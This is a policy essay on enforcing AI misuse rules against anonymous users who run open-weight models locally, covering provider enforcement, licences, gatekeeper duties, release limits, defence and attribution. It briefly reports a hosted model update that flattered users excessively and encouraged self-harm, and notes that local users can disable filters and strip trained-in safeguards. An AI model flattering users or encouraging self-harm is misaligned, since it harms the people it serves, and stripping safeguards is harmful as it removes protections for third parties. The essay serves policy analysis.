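# Enforcing AI Misuse Rules Against Anonymous Users of Open-Weight Models

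## Why misuse rules lose their usual tools when a model runs locally

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to a user's input. Anyone with the weights can copy them, alter them and run the model on any machine with enough memory. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its provider's servers, and customers reach it through an account. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, although the press often calls these models "open source".

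Developers of both hosted and downloadable models publish lists of forbidden uses, and the law forbids many of the same things. Some people ignore both. A fraudster might phone pensioners in the cloned voice of a grandchild who needs money, someone else might turn ordinary photographs of people they know into sexual images, and an intruder might use a model to search other people's software for flaws that offer a way in. If they use a hosted model, the provider may notice and can at least close the account. If they run a downloaded model on a home computer, which is what "local use" means here, no provider is watching and there is no account to close.

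### What a hosted provider can do

A case in which enforcement failed shows its steps. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. DW reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, an automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time. OpenAI has since loosened that threshold, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today.

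Enforcement starts with an account and a log of what the account holder types. Automated screening comes next, then human review, then a penalty and sometimes a referral to the police. All of these later steps depend on the log. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a law that would require providers to report clear threats. Such a law would work only because providers have logs to read.

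Providers use these tools heavily. Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. About 35,000 people appealed and about 1,000 won. Over the same months, the company sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave larger figures in a court filing described in The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026): more than 52,000 suspended accounts, more than 73,000 reports to the same centre, and close to 250 arrests during 2026. Several reports can concern one person, and xAI had every reason to present its enforcement favourably, but those arrests began with something a provider could see.

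Providers also learn from logs how offenders work. In *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. Nobody can analyze intruders who run their own models this way.

Users of hosted models can evade enforcement too. A ban stops those who don't bother to register again and slows down the rest. OpenAI has software that looks for banned users who come back, but it discovered the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account only after the killer's name became public. According to xAI, the man it sued had opened several accounts under false identities.

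### What the download removes

The same sequence fails when a person runs the model on a home computer. This person has no account with the developer, and prompts and outputs stay on the user's own disk. The developer therefore has no log to review, no account to ban and nothing to report to the police. It can publish a filter alongside the model to catch harmful requests, but users can trivially switch it off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model itself, and people have already published thousands of text models altered for that purpose.

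The developer also can no longer withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. If they had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and published a better one, but copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

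These tools are lost because of where the model runs, and open weights matter only because they let the user choose where that is. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. Such a company has accounts and logs like any other provider, so it can enforce its own rules against offenders, even though the model's developer cannot see how the model is used there. It therefore matters a good deal how many offenders could run the models without these services.

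### How much model fits on one computer

To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs all its weights in memory. The space they take, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight, since a byte is eight bits. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, as Red Hat (2026) explains in a guide for programmers. Users can then squeeze them into fewer bits, a step called quantization, at some cost in accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB at 16 bits, to take the example that Raschka, a writer on machine learning, uses. Down at 4 bits, two other sizes come out like this:

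- 30 billion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB
- 750 billion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 375 billion bytes, or 375 GB

A good gaming graphics card has 16 to 32 GB of memory, so the smaller model fits, with a little space left for working memory, which SitePoint adds to the formula separately and which grows with the length of the text. The larger model needs a server, or a workstation of a kind few individuals own. At the full 16 bits, it would need 1,500 GB. APXML's *GLM-5.3* page lists a similar figure for an actual model of that size, along with a minimum of sixteen data-centre graphics cards.

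The memory limit is not strict, because some programs can keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower than graphics memory. An intruder who leaves a search running overnight might tolerate the delay, but a fraudster using the model during a phone call could not.

Two of the three offenders, the fraudster and the image maker, can do all of their computing at home. Open voice and image generators are mostly small compared with language models, and a language model that writes a convincing script for a scam call fits easily within 15 GB. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

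The intruder is in a different position, because the open-weight models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws tend to be very large. Z.ai, for instance, reports in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. An individual who wants a model of that size will usually have to rent machines, so a company will again have a customer record and a payment. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest models sits mainly with well-resourced actors. That is reassuring about lone amateurs, but less so about intelligence services and rich criminal groups, which can buy their own servers. Small models also keep improving, so a task that needs a rented machine now may not need one in two years.

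### Licences, laws and platform rules

Three bodies of rules on AI misuse can cover a single act, and different people enforce each.

Criminal and civil law apply regardless of which model the offender used or what its licence allows, so defrauding someone with a cloned voice is still fraud. Police and prosecutors enforce criminal law, and regulators and victims can bring civil cases, but all of them need a defendant whom a court can reach.

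Platform rules are the conditions that a phone carrier, social network, payment processor or model host sets for its own service. The company enforces them itself by blocking a call, deleting a post or closing an account. It can do this without knowing who the offender is, which makes these rules unusually useful against anonymous users. But the rules apply only within the company's service, and the offender can come back under a new account.

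The remaining tool is the licence under which a developer publishes its weights, together with any acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Only the developer can enforce these. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. The twelve developers that released the weights of their main models had slightly longer lists on average than the eighteen that did not (24.5 items against 20). The difference is small compared with the variation within each group, but Klyman plausibly suggests that one cause is that a developer loses little by adding a ban it cannot enforce.

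Developers have nonetheless cited these policies when governments have asked about risk. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether open models could harm people's rights and safety, and Meta pointed to Llama 2's acceptable use policy as part of its answer.

Most popular open-weight models have no acceptable use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found one for 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in January 2026. Another 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use, change and pass on the model with few conditions. A wider count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found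 licences with rules of conduct on 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 Hugging Face models that had a licence. Someone who commits fraud with an Apache-licensed model is therefore breaking the law but not the model's licence.

Where a policy does exist, it binds users only weakly. Chae and colleagues observe that a person can download a model without ever agreeing to the policy, and that American courts are sceptical of terms placed behind a link. Some developers don't mention the policy where users would see it. Alibaba, for example, leaves its Qwen policy off the model pages, where the licence is usually Apache 2.0, which grants the freedoms the policy is meant to withhold. Developers also have no practical way to notice a breach. McDuff and colleagues, who favour licences that restrict use and built a tool for writing them, call the means of tracking compliance "severely lacking".

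Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers have much to license. A licence for model weights rests on copyright, which may well not cover them, since a court could regard weights as purely functional. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. Courts in some American jurisdictions refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so it doesn't bind someone who gets the file from a friend. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are wrong than rely on private terms, some of which exist mainly to hold back competitors.

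When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of suspended accounts but of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms over misuse. Their explanation was that the terms might well not hold up in court, since neither a shortage of test cases nor the cost of suing could account for the lack of suits. Almost all open image models came with terms that banned sexual images of people who had not consented, a great many users made them anyway, and the companies could afford lawyers. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but relied on public law rather than on a licence.

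In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. It asked for damages and a permanent ban. The Next Web understood this to be the first case an AI company had brought against a user over what its own system produced, and Reuters, according to Quartz, called it one of the first. If The Next Web is right, no developer of an open-weight model had sued a user over misuse before then.

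The case is a poor guide to local use. Grok is a hosted model. Police had already arrested Harwood in February, so xAI knew whom to sue. The complaint also describes the accounts, the prompts, Grok's refusals and the rewording that followed each refusal, which only a host could know. The developer of an open-weight model would have none of this evidence. It would need to learn that the images existed, show that they came from its model (watermarks could help in theory, though users can strip them), and find the person before the doubts about copyright and contract came up.

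California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires a developer to revoke a model's licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the model so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. Losing the licence might worry a business, but it doesn't stop an unknown person from running the copy on their laptop.

Licences still have some use. Klyman expects companies to comply because they fear legal trouble, and notes that most individuals don't want to break the rules. A model host can also learn from a policy what the developer considers abuse. But these effects are limited to people who can be found or who would have behaved well anyway.

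### Degrees of anonymity

"Anonymous" covers several situations that call for different responses. Many offenders use only a pseudonym, such as a made-up username, perhaps with an email address opened for the purpose. Often a company also has a payment record or the network address they logged in from, and a court order can sometimes turn those into a name. Harwood's alleged false identities were of this kind.

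Other offenders also hide their network address by sending traffic through intermediate machines. A platform can still close the account, but the address in its records leads to somebody else's machine. Attribution, which means linking an act to the machine, group or person behind it, becomes slow and may fail.

Some users remain out of reach even when they are identified. Daily Maverick (2024) carried a Reuters report that researchers at Chinese military institutes had used Llama for a model called ChatBIT. Reuters had the researchers' names, and Meta said any such use was unauthorised. But Meta could do little, because the model was public and a Chinese military researcher has little reason to fear an American company's licence.

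Local use also helps offenders who make no effort to disguise themselves, because running the model produces no record outside their own computer. A fraudster can clone a voice unobserved and begins to leave traces elsewhere only when dialling the first number.

### Where the offender still needs someone else

Misuse of an open-weight model involves up to five steps: getting the weights, adapting them, running them, reaching victims and getting paid. The table shows whom each step depends on for each of the three offenders.

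| Step | Fraudster with cloned voices | Maker of sexual images | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the weights | A model host, or anyone with a copy | A model host, or anyone with a copy | A model host, or anyone with a copy |
| Adapt them | Often unnecessary | Often done already by a stranger who shares the altered model | Rented machines, if the model is large |
| Run them | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody for a small model, usually a cloud firm for the largest |
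| Reach victims | Phone carriers or messaging apps | Social networks, image sites or messaging apps, if the images leave the computer | Internet providers and often rented servers |
| Get paid | Banks, payment firms or cryptocurrency exchanges | Payment firms, if the images are for sale | Cryptocurrency exchanges or buyers of stolen data, unless the aim is spying |

The early steps offer fewer chances for enforcement than the table might suggest. An offender needs to get the weights only once, and when hosts remove a model, existing copies remain. Adapting a large model takes more memory than running it, because the computer has to store extra values for every parameter it changes, but the work only has to be done once for everybody. Tse and colleagues note that a single altered version can spread to many users. An image maker with no technical skill can therefore start from a derivative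 model somebody else built.

The three cases differ later on. The fraudster needs the phone network and the payment system for every victim. An intruder with a small model depends on other companies mainly for connections and servers, and one who wants the strongest open-weight models usually depends on a cloud firm too. Many image makers want to humiliate someone, and they need a platform to do it but no payment. Others never share the pictures, so their only outside help was the download, which a copy from a friend could have replaced.

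## Four views on where the rules should be enforced

A fraudster or image maker who runs a model at home is beyond the developer's control, but others can still act. Police and courts can pursue the person. Phone carriers, cloud firms and payment companies can refuse to serve them. Developers, with or without government backing, can keep the most dangerous weights off the internet. The people and organisations being targeted can strengthen their own defences. Most writers on open-weight models want some of each and disagree mainly about who should do the most.

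### Pursue the user

On one view, the law should punish people for what they do with a tool, and the tool's maker should not be held responsible for their crimes. Someone who clones a grandchild's voice to steal a pensioner's savings chose to commit fraud, while other people use the same model to narrate audiobooks.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website-building software Drupal, sets out the reasoning in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Anyone can copy Drupal and use it to run a fraudulent site. The site's owner controls what it does, so the owner is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is not responsible "merely because someone used its code". By the same reasoning, people who deliberately misuse an AI model are responsible for the misuse.

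Buytaert also holds others responsible for what they control. The Drupal project controls how it handles reports of security flaws, so it is responsible for that. In the same way, AI developers are responsible for testing a model and deciding whether to release it, hosts for showing where a model came from and checking its files, and product builders for what their systems may do without a person's approval. Buytaert compares this to drink-driving, where the driver must obey the blood-alcohol limit and, in many American states, a bar that served a visibly drunk customer can also be liable. The principle therefore supports pursuing the user, but it doesn't support the idea that only the user is responsible.

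*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting access to weights, makes a similar division. It assigns criminal and civil liability to people who cause foreseeable harm through large-scale misuse. Companies that deploy modified models carry product liability under European Union law.

In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, made a related case to American policymakers in a joint statement against early restrictions on open-weight models (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They apply the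 argument for pursuing the user to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, by calling for targeted legal and commercial measures against people who do it unlawfully rather than sweeping limits on the technique. Against cyberattacks, they rely on defenders having equally good models as well as on law enforcement. Many signatories also have a financial interest in open models. For example, Nvidia sells chips that run them and Hugging Face distributes the weights.

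Pursuing the user places no burden on lawful users and mostly needs no new law, but it does need a defendant. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how a similar approach fared against copyright infringement. Before home internet connections, large-scale infringement took substantial investment in copying and distribution, so the big offenders were businesses. Online, mass infringement came from many small favours between friends and strangers. The US Congress responded in 1997 with the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works without seeking any profit, but infringement did not fall back to its earlier level.

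Zittrain attributes this partly to Congress, which created the new offence without giving its enforcement more money or a higher priority. Someone who favours pursuing users could fairly reply that the government never properly tried it. Still, the makers of sexual images are much like the file sharers, since they are numerous, amateur and often unpaid. Fraudsters are more like the old bootleggers because they run a kind of business.

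### Put duties on intermediaries

As individuals became harder to catch, lawmakers turned to the companies those individuals relied on. The legal theory behind this comes from Reinier Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have prevented. A gatekeeper is a private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Kraakman had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people with no right to work.

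Zittrain quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability made sense:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

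Gatekeeper liability supplements ordinary prosecution, because it is justified only where penalties on wrongdoers fail. If the police can catch most voice-cloning fraudsters, there is little reason to burden phone companies. Gatekeepers' incentives also differ. A bank that has to refund defrauded customers already has an incentive to stop fraudulent payments, whereas a phone company may earn a little from every call it connects, including fraudulent ones.

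The requirement that gatekeepers be reliable is the hardest to meet. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that a gatekeeper's main power is to withhold a service. How well this works against deliberate wrongdoers depends largely on how easily they can "contract around honest gatekeepers". A company that wants to sell shares on false accounts needs an auditor, but it only has to find one who is dishonest. By the same test, phone carriers make better gatekeepers than model hosts, because a fraudster needs a carrier for every new victim, while an offender needs a host only once, to download the model.

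Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a whistleblower reports suspicious conduct to the authorities, and a chaperone watches a client over a long relationship and steers what the client does. A cloud firm that checks its customers' identities is a bouncer, as is a model host that removes a derivative model built for abuse. Only a company that runs the model for its customers sees enough to be a chaperone, and people who run a model locally don't use such a company.

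Detection is also harder when the offender runs the model. A hosted provider can mark everything its model produces so that other companies can recognise it. Local users can omit the marks, and Tse and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for social networks to tell synthetic images and voices from real ones. A phone carrier that looks at calling patterns avoids some of this difficulty, because a scam campaign can produce unusual patterns whether or not the voice is real.

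A badly worded duty can reward a company for not looking for misuse. Zittrain describes two American online services that were sued over their users' defamatory posts. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court believed that it did not screen what people uploaded. In 1995, a court treated Prodigy, which advertised itself as family-friendly and did screen posts, as a publisher rather than a mere distributor. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now want to become more passive. Congress passed a law overriding the decision the following year. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) describes the law as shielding services whether they leave unlawful content up or take steps against it.

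Corporate law has the same problem. Kraakman reports research by Jennifer Arlen showing that a firm strictly liable for its employees' crimes may monitor them too little, because whatever it finds can be used against it. Similarly, a model host that was liable for every abusive file in its library, however careful it was, would have good reason to avoid reading the descriptions. One remedy for firms is to hold them liable only if they failed to take reasonable steps. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) proposes requiring gatekeepers to act early, on a threshold they can't avoid with a "head-in-the-sand" approach, and to send what they learn to a single regulator.

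Writers on AI have applied the idea of chokepoints to both downloads and rented computers. A chokepoint is an intermediary, or a small group of them, that many offenders need and few can replace. In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

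In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the United States should ban models that fail a safety assessment. To the objection that only outlaws would then have these models, MacCarthy replies that an outlaw would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. MacCarthy expects the ban to drive dangerous models underground, where they would have little appeal to ordinary businesses. MacCarthy concedes that offshore hosts and customers are a real problem, and proposes cooperation with China, backed by the threat of exclusion from the American market.

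MacCarthy's reply is strong for models too large to run at home, and weak for a smaller one that somebody has already downloaded.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, the best-known proposal about cloud firms comes from Egan and Heim. They want the US government to require companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development to verify who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Later work expands these companies' role to include record-keeping, verification and enforcement. But Egan and Heim focused on people who build advanced systems, and an intruder who rents a few machines to run a finished model is a smaller and less conspicuous customer. *Beyond Training* also cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models make this approach partly obsolete because people can run them in far more places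 than a few big clouds.

Kraakman's theory also accounts for burdens on innocent third parties, but critics think it gives them too little weight. Laidlaw objects that it treats the people whose access gatekeepers control mainly as sources of misconduct and largely leaves out their rights to privacy and free expression. Private companies also make gatekeeping decisions without the duties that bind public officials. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article about firms that regulators enlist to police other firms, describes the approach as promising for regulators short of money but warns that it risks "unaccountable authority" if they design it badly.

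Khawam describes an episode that shows how a duty to check customers can go wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. Anthropic at least had accounts for its users, unlike a site that lets strangers download files.

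### Restrict release

In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company, but the ruling had no practical effect on how people distributed and used such software. Zittrain concluded that as networks lost their central services, pressure would shift to software developers. Governments might ask them to write programs that somebody could recall or alter after a user misused them. Nobody can recall or alter weights on a stranger's disk, so the pressure on AI developers comes earlier, when they decide whether to publish.

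Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". The three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and they reject a choice between open and closed. Under their tiered approach, a developer that wants to publish a more capable model has to show stronger evidence that people can manage its risks. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they suggest that in future only verified users might get some weights, and only for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict who may use them. A tier like that would be fragile, because one verified user could make a restricted release open by passing on the file.

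At present each developer decides alone whether its model is safe to release. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for extra safety tests. The company trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions to see how dangerous others could make it. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders have no way to tell.

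A tiered rule would also have to distinguish between very different models. Among the ten most-downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. Özcan and colleagues call size an imperfect guide to danger, but a useful reminder that a single rule for all open-weight models would make little sense.

*How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) gives a reason to think that withholding weights would deny them to serious criminals as well as amateurs. Harris, who used to work at Meta, estimates that hundreds or even thousands of criminal syndicates, militaries, terrorist groups and intelligence agencies could use a strong model. Only a very few could train one, because that can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rest depend on free downloads. The argument holds only as long as nobody else publishes an equivalent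 model, and the best open-weight models now come from China, where American release rules don't apply.

MacCarthy rejects the usual objection to testing models before release, which is that testing is pointless because users can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. People can also strip the safeguards from hosted models, by distillation or further training, and MacCarthy points out that nobody takes this as a reason to leave them out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* instead uses the same fact to argue that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. Researchers used further training to remove the safeguards from both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, and the open-weight Llama 2.

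Both arguments overstate the similarity, because OpenAI knows who paid to fine-tune its hosted model and can stop offering it. The objection is still relevant to testing models for local use. Testing a model as published reveals little about the version a determined user will end up with, so evaluators need to test it with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Supporters of limits disagree widely about where to set them. Harris proposed in 2023 that governments pause new open releases until developers met a set of requirements, and that they register and license models above a threshold. Any one of several features would put a model in the higher-risk group, including more than 10 billion parameters or a training cost above $100,000. Ten billion parameters at 4 bits each take 5 GB, so the rule would cover models that run on an ordinary laptop. It would therefore apply to the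 fraudster's and the image maker's tools, but also to a great many harmless models.

Buytaert, by contrast, would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass deaths or something comparable, and expressly excludes fraud and abuse. The test might therefore one day block a model built for hacking, but never a voice cloner. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the test, but thought one eventually would.

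Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has taken a position between them. *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) dates the company's statement to a few days after the industry letter. According to Buytaert, critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Amodei denied it, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones, so its interest is opposite to Nvidia's.

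Export controls are another way to restrict release. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that they would require developers to check who is downloading their models, so access would no longer be open. They would also do little about domestic misuse, because a fraudster running a model on a computer in the United States exports nothing.

### Defend the targets

Advocates of defence expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do. Their main example is Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic did not publish the model. Through Project Glasswing, it at first gave access only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and patch their own flaws.

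*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that such limits help only in the short term. Open models trail the best closed ones by perhaps six to nine months, so an openly available equivalent of Mythos would arrive within about a year. The article recommends using that time to strengthen the systems under attack. Mythos finds flaws but doesn't solve the problem of patching them, and the organisations that handle flaw reports were already struggling to keep up. The article calls for faster patching and suggests software that detects intruders by their behaviour, even when the flaw they exploited is unknown. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

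The Stimson article also argues that each limit on access gives a few companies and officials more power over who may use AI and for what. The export directive that took Mythos and Fable offline in June came soon after a public quarrel over the military use of Claude, which made people wonder whether the government was managing a risk or disciplining a company. The article still accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind.

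Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to the same announcement in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026). Lambert recalls that people predicted disaster from open weights after GPT-2 in 2019 and after GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. Lambert also doubts that an open copy of Mythos would help many people, arguing that it would strengthen the best attackers without giving "a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". If the model has 8 trillion parameters, which Lambert says is a guess, it might need about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at some $10,000 a day. The number of chips is plausible because at 8 bits per parameter the weights would take 8,000 GB, and each H100 has 80 GB of memory.

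That estimate is only partly reassuring, because a model smaller than Mythos could match its hacking ability. Lambert expects open models to fall behind in general ability but is far more optimistic that they will stay close on narrow coding tasks, and guesses that most of Mythos's hacking skill came from training on code. Lambert accepts that cybersecurity abuse may be a red line beyond which publishing weights becomes morally grey.

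Lambert calls the delay between closed and open models, put at 6 to 18 months, "a total blessing" because it gives everyone time to see what the strongest models can do before similar ones can be downloaded. The Stimson article treats a similar delay as proof that restriction can't last. Both readings are reasonable, but the delay is useful only if defenders use it. Glasswing, the leading example of the defensive approach, gave them a head start because Anthropic restricted the model's release.

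Others want defence built into ordinary services. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research institute, thinks the debate pays too much attention to chips and too little to the places where AI systems "actually meet the world", such as cloud services, identity systems, monitoring tools and security controls. Wherever an intruder runs a model, it eventually has to log in to somebody else's machine.

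Nearly all of this concerns hacking. Developers can patch software and banks can delay suspicious transfers, but a teenager has no similar way to stop a classmate from turning a school photograph into a sexual image. Lambert says image generators crossed their own red line some time ago, because anyone can use open-weight models to make such images. Defending the targets amounts to removing the images quickly and helping afterwards.

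### Where the views combine

The positions depend on one another more than their supporters tend to admit. MacCarthy's ban on a failed model would have no effect unless Hugging Face and the cloud firms obeyed it, so a limit on release becomes a duty on intermediaries once a copy is out. A cloud firm that checks its customers' identities gives the police a name, which makes it easier to pursue the user. Delayed releases give defenders the time they need to patch.

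Several authors deliberately combine the approaches. Özcan and colleagues want safeguards that are harder to remove, standards for release, and a more resilient society. Their examples of resilience include stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would fall on the companies that make the DNA and so is in effect a duty on intermediaries. Harris reasons in a similar way, starting from the harms. Most misuse of open models depends on either a distribution channel, such as a social network or phone service, or an attack surface, Harris's term for a point of weakness such as a supplier of dangerous biological material. Harris would set a binding deadline for the companies that run these channels and attack surfaces to protect them, and would pause open releases until developers had met their own requirements.

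There are also conflicts. According to the Stimson article, restriction uses up money and attention that defence needs. Identity checks on downloads would help the police but, if Just Security is right, would also end open access for everyone who has done nothing wrong. Strict monitoring by cloud firms gives offenders another reason to run models on their own graphics cards.

### What the disagreement turns on

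The first question is whether the police can identify people who misuse models locally often enough to deter others. If they can, there is no reason under Kraakman's test to put duties on anyone else. The answer may differ by offence. Someone who makes sexual images of a classmate may be anonymous to the developer and the platform but still be one of thirty people who could have taken the original photograph. A fraudster who phones strangers from another country has no such connection to the victims.

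Pressure on intermediaries might reduce harm or merely move it. Criminologists use the term displacement when offenders switch to another service, method or place after one closes. Displacement is usually partial. If a phone company blocks 1,000 scam calls a day and 700 of them come back through other carriers, people still receive 300 fewer. The extent of displacement depends largely on how many substitutes there are, what they cost, and whether a court can reach them. Displacement can also cause new harm if offenders move from a company that keeps records and answers subpoenas to one that does neither.

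As small models improve, intruders could run them on their own computers instead of rented machines, so a duty on cloud firms may lose its force within a few years. Fraudsters will still need phone lines and payments as long as their victims have telephones and bank accounts, so a duty on the companies closest to the victims should last longer.

Finally, people disagree about whether defence can replace enforcement, and about who should bear the burden. With defence, targets such as hospitals pay for better security even though somebody else chose to attack them. Duties on intermediaries and limits on release put much of the burden on lawful users, who lose privacy, convenience or access to the model. Under either arrangement, developers of open-weight models could bear very little of it. Harris would change that by making them liable for harm from any misuse they could reasonably have foreseen.

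## Can the person behind the misuse be identified?

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer has nothing to trace, but a later phone call, forum post or payment may still be traceable to a person. Whether pursuing users can work as a policy depends largely on how often this happens.

### Machines, people and responsible parties

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three questions about who did something: which machine carried out the act, which person was at the keyboard, and which party is ultimately responsible. Lin imagines a break-in at a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from Karen's computer in Arkansas, but George is controlling it from Greece. George works for a Russian crime group whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the San Francisco facility. Someone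 who wants to block the traffic only needs to identify Karen's computer. A prosecutor needs to identify George, and a diplomat would want to know whether the dinner conversation led to the break-in.

Someone who misuses an image model alone is also the party responsible for the misuse. But a caller who commits fraud with a cloned voice may work for a business that runs the scam, so catching the caller may not shut the business down.

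*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. The tactical level concerns how an intrusion happened, the operational level concerns what kind of attack and attacker it involved, and the strategic level concerns who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from technical evidence to motive, so Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. They also observe that the damage done often decides how much effort a case gets. They are writing about attacks on states and companies, but this is worse for small victims, since a pensioner who loses $3,000 is unlikely to get a forensic team.

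Lin describes how a trace usually proceeds. The attacked computer holds the network address of the machine that contacted it, and public registries show which internet provider controls that address. Investigators subpoena the provider for the subscriber's name, then get a warrant to search the subscriber's computer, which may point to another machine further back. The trace can fail at any step. The provider may have deleted its logs, or may share one address among many customers. The next machine may be in a country that won't help. Tor, a free system that relays encrypted traffic through several computers around the world, hides the origin from the start. Even a complete trace identifies only a machine, which several people may use.

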